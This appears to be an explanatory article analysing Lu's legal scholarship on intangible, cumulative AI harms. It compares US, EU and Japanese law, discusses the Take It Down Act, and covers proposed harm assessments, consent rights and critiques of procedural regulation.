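Lu presented the typology to general readers in *The Conversation* on 21 November 2024. *How the Law Can Tame Artificial Intelligence*, the version Gizmodo republished, calls the problem "intangible, cumulative harm". Lu is less cautious in the essay than in parts of the draft, stating that addictive design traps teenagers in overuse and leads to anxiety, depression and self-harm. Three days after the essay appeared, she discussed social media algorithms on KCBS Radio in San Francisco. Her CV lists an invitation to translate the essay for Gizmodo Japan.

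The Legal Theory Blog featured the article as "highly recommended", according to American University. Lawrence Solum, the legal scholar who runs the blog, had already heard Lu present the draft in his course.

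## Gaps in US, EU and Japanese law, and the proposed remedies

In the 2024 draft, Lu compares how the United States, the European Union and Japan deal with AI harms. She finds something worth copying in each system but concludes that all three miss harms that are hard to see or build up over time.

### The United States: consumer protection

Lu calls the American approach "legal consumerism" because it treats the people AI affects mainly as consumers. Its strength is that old laws can cover new technology. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids discrimination in lending whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision.

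Where no specific law applies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives its customers if it advertises a biased product as free of bias. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after alleging that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

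Lu finds gaps in this protection. Federal law gives people no right to challenge the correlations an algorithm draws from their data, even when a company uses those correlations to influence their behavior. Discrimination law protects listed characteristics such as race, but an algorithm can disadvantage people through proxies or categories that no statute lists. Companies do not have to warn users that an interface is addictive. The law's focus on individual consumers also makes it hard to address harm to groups, or to people who never bought anything from the company.

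Lu's criticism applies less well to the FTC's legal powers because, as she notes, the agency already accepts that a small harm to many consumers can be a substantial injury. But the FTC struggles to find such harms at companies that disclose little, and Lu expects it to pursue only the few cases that attract public attention.

Lu does not discuss most state law, although Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing, and to assess the systems involved. In 2025 the legislature postponed the statute's effective date from February to June 2026. As passed, the statute addressed part of her criticism about equality, but it did not cover manipulation or addictive design.

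In a January 2025 outlook, republished by Local News Matters, Lu expected the new Trump administration to deregulate AI and the states to take the lead. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI that month, and most federal bills stalled. A footnote in Lu's 2024 draft had warned that future federal legislation might override state AI laws, but her outlook did not repeat the warning. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) described threats from Congress and the administration to override those laws that December.

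### The Take It Down Act

Congress did pass one law on a specific AI harm, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the images show a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the FTC enforces these requirements.

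In her May 2025 essay for *The Conversation*, *How the Take It Down Act tackles nonconsensual deepfake porn*, Lu called the law a "critical milestone" because its fast, standard procedure gives victims back some control. But victims must find the images themselves, which may be impossible if the images circulate in private forums or encrypted networks. The Act may not reach those places either. Victims must also submit a statement and their contact details, with no guarantee that the platform will protect this information.

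She also thinks the Act treats coercion too narrowly, because it rules out consent obtained through threats but not through subtler pressure in unequal relationships. Distributors may escape liability if nobody can show harm, and victims often struggle to document distress or a damaged reputation.

Lu's main objection is that the law applies only after an image is published, when other people may already have copied it. She wants platforms to have incentives to find such images themselves. She also warns that platforms overwhelmed by removal requests may adopt automated filters that invade privacy and remove legitimate material. Her proposal conflicts with her concern about privacy, because a platform can hardly look for images without scanning what people upload. It could limit the intrusion by checking uploads only against digital fingerprints of images that victims have reported, but it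 would then miss new deepfakes.

The Act's passage supports Lu's view that lawmakers neglect harms they cannot see. Deepfake victims could describe what had happened to them, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Brookings contrasts the Act with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies assess automated decision systems for bias and privacy threats. It was first proposed in 2019, and Congress had still not passed it when Brookings wrote.

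### The European Union: sorting systems by risk

Lu calls the European approach "legal fundamentalism" because it starts from fundamental rights. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans some uses outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet.
- **High risk:** systems used in hiring, for example, are subject to duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.
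- **Transparency risk:** companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake.
- **Minimal risk:** the Act adds no duties.

This system's strength is that it requires companies to look for problems before anyone is hurt. Lu objects that it judges each practice largely in isolation. The Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so a company could influence people a little at a time without violating the ban. Many systems that recommend content or favour some customers over others fall into the lower risk levels. Shops can still use facial recognition in public, because the ban on live identification there applies only to law enforcement.

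Lu understates how far EU law recognises that harm can accumulate. Under Recital 29 of the AI Act, significant harm includes harm that may accumulate over time. Recitals do not bind courts, but they guide how courts read the law. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to carry out a yearly assessment of the risks their recommendation systems pose to minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights, to reduce those risks and to undergo an independent audit. Lu mentions this law only in a footnote. She concentrates on the AI Act because other countries may copy it. That is a good reason to study it closely, but her analysis does not show that EU law as a whole ignores social media feeds.

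Her criticism of the remedies is stronger. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but it gives them no right to compensation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over damage caused by AI.

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The delay would not address Lu's objection that the Act's categories are wrong.

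### Japan: voluntary guidelines

Lu calls Japan's approach "ethical activism". It assumes that companies will often follow well-made ethical standards voluntarily. The government issued social principles for AI in 2019, followed by guidelines for AI developers and users. The guidelines recommend that companies log a system's inputs and outputs and explain decisions that significantly affect people's rights. In 2022 the government encouraged companies to publish information on how they govern AI.

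Lu admires the breadth of these documents. They cover developers, business users and data providers, and later versions ask companies to consider effects on society as well as individual users. But they are voluntary, so a company can publicise its privacy software without disclosing that its product manipulates customers. The guidelines also do not specify which harms matter most, which groups to protect or how to deal with harm that builds up across several systems.

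Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Under the law, the government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give companies guidance, but there are no fines, and companies are only expected to make an effort to cooperate. The government can therefore learn about harms more easily, but the law doesn't impose the binding duties Lu calls for.

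### The AI harm assessment

Lu's three remedies draw on US, EU and Japanese law. She takes impact assessments mainly from the EU, individual choice from consumer law, and public disclosure partly from Japan.

For the AI harm assessment, Lu lists eight tasks, which fall into four groups:

- **Who is affected, and how:** count the users a system may affect, check for harm to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and consider groups that share a background, trait or behaviour.
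- **Accumulation:** estimate how the harms add up, both within the system and in combination with other systems.
- **Alternatives:** look for less harmful designs, data practices or business models, study whether each is feasible, then choose one and give reasons.
- **Safeguards:** document the training data, algorithms and results, and explain how well the measures against harm work.

A company would do this before releasing a product and continue afterwards, since some harms appear only in use. It would appoint an "algorithmic controller", an employee with the authority to evaluate and correct harms across teams. This directly addresses accountability paucity, because a regulator would know whom to ask. But the controller would still work for the company, and the draft does not protect that person from pressure to approve a profitable product.

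Companies would also report periodically to regulators on systems that involve significant harm. This duty is meant to provide the outside scrutiny that Lu says European assessments lack. But her threshold has the same problem as the European ban on manipulation, since a company could decide that a small, repeated harm was not significant and not report it. The law would need to apply the threshold to the accumulated harm, and regulators would need the power to inspect assessments that companies had not reported.

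### An illustration: a video feed for teenagers

The company and figures in this example are invented. A short-video app has two million users aged 13 to 17. In a trial, a new ranking system kept each of them watching for an extra four minutes a day.

Before release, the controller records how many teenagers the system will affect and adds an estimate for younger children who lie about their age. The system infers users' moods from what they watch late at night, which affects privacy. It selects videos that are hard to stop watching, which affects autonomy, and the lost sleep affects safety. It also shows extra dieting videos to 100,000 teenagers who have lingered on such videos before, so the controller assesses those teenagers as a separate group.

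Four minutes a day comes to about 24 hours a year. If a teenager uses three other apps with the same effect, the total is about 97 hours. The company knows its own figure but not its competitors', so it can only guess at the total. A regulator with reports from all four companies could calculate the total, which may be the best argument for Lu's reporting duty.

The controller then compares alternatives. Turning off autoplay after 10 p.m. would remove three of the four extra minutes and cost 1% of advertising revenue. Ranking videos by what teenagers later say was worth their time would remove all four minutes but cost 5%. The company chooses the first option and explains why.

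After release, the controller finds that some teenagers have moved their viewing to the early morning. The company has to record this and change its safeguards.

Lu's eight tasks would not have forced the company to choose the less harmful design. Similarly, American environmental review requires federal agencies to study the alternatives to a project but not to choose the least damaging one. The process can still change decisions because it creates a record that critics can use. Its effect depends on who sees that record and what they can do about it.

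### Rights to accept or refuse

An assessment covers people in general, but individuals differ in how much risk they will accept. Lu's second remedy would therefore let people choose whether a company can use a system on them. An opt-in rule would require the company to get a person's agreement first, while an opt-out rule would let it proceed until the person refuses.

Lu would require opt-in consent for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and the profiling of vulnerable groups such as children. She would also require it for automated decisions in employment, health care, housing, education and the courts, and for designs that worsen users' health by exploiting their weaknesses. Opt-out rules would cover subtler targeting such as behavioural marketing, including many shopping recommendations.

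Companies could not punish people for refusing, for instance by charging them more or giving them worse service. They would have to explain the choice simply, treat refusal as the default for potentially harmful practices and process requests promptly. Lu expects the prospect of losing users' data to push companies towards less harmful designs.

Her allocation has some odd results. She treats hypernudging, the constant adjustment of people's options, as a serious threat to autonomy, but gives it only an opt-out rule, and people are unlikely to refuse something they do not notice. She applies an opt-in rule to designs that make people ill, but few people would knowingly agree to one, so a ban would be simpler. The draft also leaves open whether the child or a parent would consent to the teenagers' feed.

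Lu praised a draft of California's privacy rules that included rights to opt out of behavioural advertising and the profiling of children. The final rules, approved in September 2025, dropped behavioural advertising from the section on automated decisions, removing one of the rights closest to Lu's concern about gradual influence. The section concentrates on significant decisions such as hiring and lending, and the rights it keeps resemble existing discrimination law. Companies must comply with it from January 2027.

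### The cost to innovation

Lu argues that governments tend to favour innovation over civil rights because the benefits of innovation are concrete, the harms are obscure, and technology companies have political influence. Lu proposes procedures instead of bans, reasoning that companies can adapt procedures to different uses, the public keeps the benefits of useful systems, and the resulting reports help lawmakers write better rules later.

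Lu accepts that a ban or strict limit could ideally protect people better. But she expects strong industry resistance in the United States, and thinks individual rights are more likely to be adopted because some states are already considering them.

In the draft, Lu does not estimate what these remedies would cost and acknowledges that the question needs more research. Much of the cost of an assessment is fixed, so it would be a greater burden for a start-up than for Google. An opt-in rule for hiring could also require employers to run a second, human process for applicants who declined. Lu proposes no exemption for small companies, but a legislature could reduce the burden by starting with systems that affect many people or make important decisions.

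### Risk regulation and harm-based regulation

Lu wants the law to treat AI harms "as harms and not mere risks". Risk regulation, as Kaminski describes it in *The Developing Law of AI*, aims to reduce risks across a population, often through an expert agency rather than the courts. It can prevent injuries that nobody could prove in a lawsuit, but it can also allow a system that is acceptable on average and still seriously harms a particular person.

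Under Lu's harm-based regulation, a regulator would assess, for example, how a feed affects teenagers' sleep and privacy over a year, regardless of the feed's risk category. Individuals would also have a say through rights to accept or refuse.

Lu's harm-centred proposal is closer to an improved version of risk regulation, with a better list of what to look for, than to a replacement for it. Its assessments, reports and oversight by regulators are standard tools of risk regulation, and its opt-in and opt-out rights work before an injury occurs. Lu leaves tort law and remedies to future reform, although a framework centred on harm might be expected to include compensation.

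### Are procedures enough?

*Against AI Half Measures*, a critique of procedural regulation by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, appears in the same issue of the *Florida Law Review* as Lu's article. It argues that American AI policy relies too much on transparency, technical fixes such as reducing bias, voluntary ethics and individual control. The paper is about AI policy in general, but its argument applies to much of what Lu proposes.

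Hartzog and colleagues warn that companies turn audits and assessments into box-ticking. Offering people more choices can overwhelm them, and companies design those choices. Even technical improvements can backfire, because more accurate facial recognition is more useful to anyone who wants to abuse it. They want lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all, and to ban the most dangerous ones.

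For other systems they recommend duties of loyalty and care. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from exploiting people who trust it. This could help with intangible harm, since American law can treat the betrayal of a trusting relationship as an injury even without financial loss. The video app would breach the duty if it knowingly kept teenagers awake to sell advertising. The duty would protect a passer-by less if a shop camera recorded their face, because they have no relationship with the company that made the system. Lu's assessment could include such people if lawmakers widened its first task, which refers only to users.

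The two positions are compatible in principle, since Hartzog and colleagues consider transparency and other procedures worth having alongside stricter rules, and Lu presents her procedures as a foundation for such rules. They disagree mainly about what should come first. Lu thinks lawmakers need better information before they can write good prohibitions. Hartzog and colleagues fear that weak rules make a harmful technology seem legitimate and lead people to think lawmakers have done enough.

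The history of privacy law lends their warning some support, since decades of notices and consent forms have not prevented widespread tracking. Lu's assessments would require more of companies than those notices did, but she sets no date or condition for moving to stricter rules. A statute could set one, for example by automatically banning autoplay for minors if two years of reports showed that voluntary changes had not reduced teenagers' late-night viewing.

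### General-purpose systems

Lu's definition of AI includes large language models, but her assessment works best for a system with one known purpose. An employer can list the people a hiring tool will judge and compare its errors across groups. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do the same for every customer who will use it to write software, give medical advice or tutor children. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that policymakers designed many regulatory tools for task-specific AI, and those tools contain assumptions about how AI works.

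Lu's requirement to continue the assessment after release helps, because a developer can learn from how people use a model. But the draft refers to developers, adopters and "entities" without dividing the eight tasks among them. If a clinic builds an appointment service on another company's model, for example, the developer knows how the model was trained and the clinic knows who the patients are. A workable law might have the developer test for weaknesses common to many uses and pass on the results, while the clinic assesses the effects on its patients.

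Agentic AI, the subject of Lu's 2025 talk to state legislators, makes that division harder. An agent may use several companies' services to complete one task, and each company may see only its own step. Unless someone assessed the whole sequence, harm could accumulate across the steps even though no single assessment showed a serious problem.
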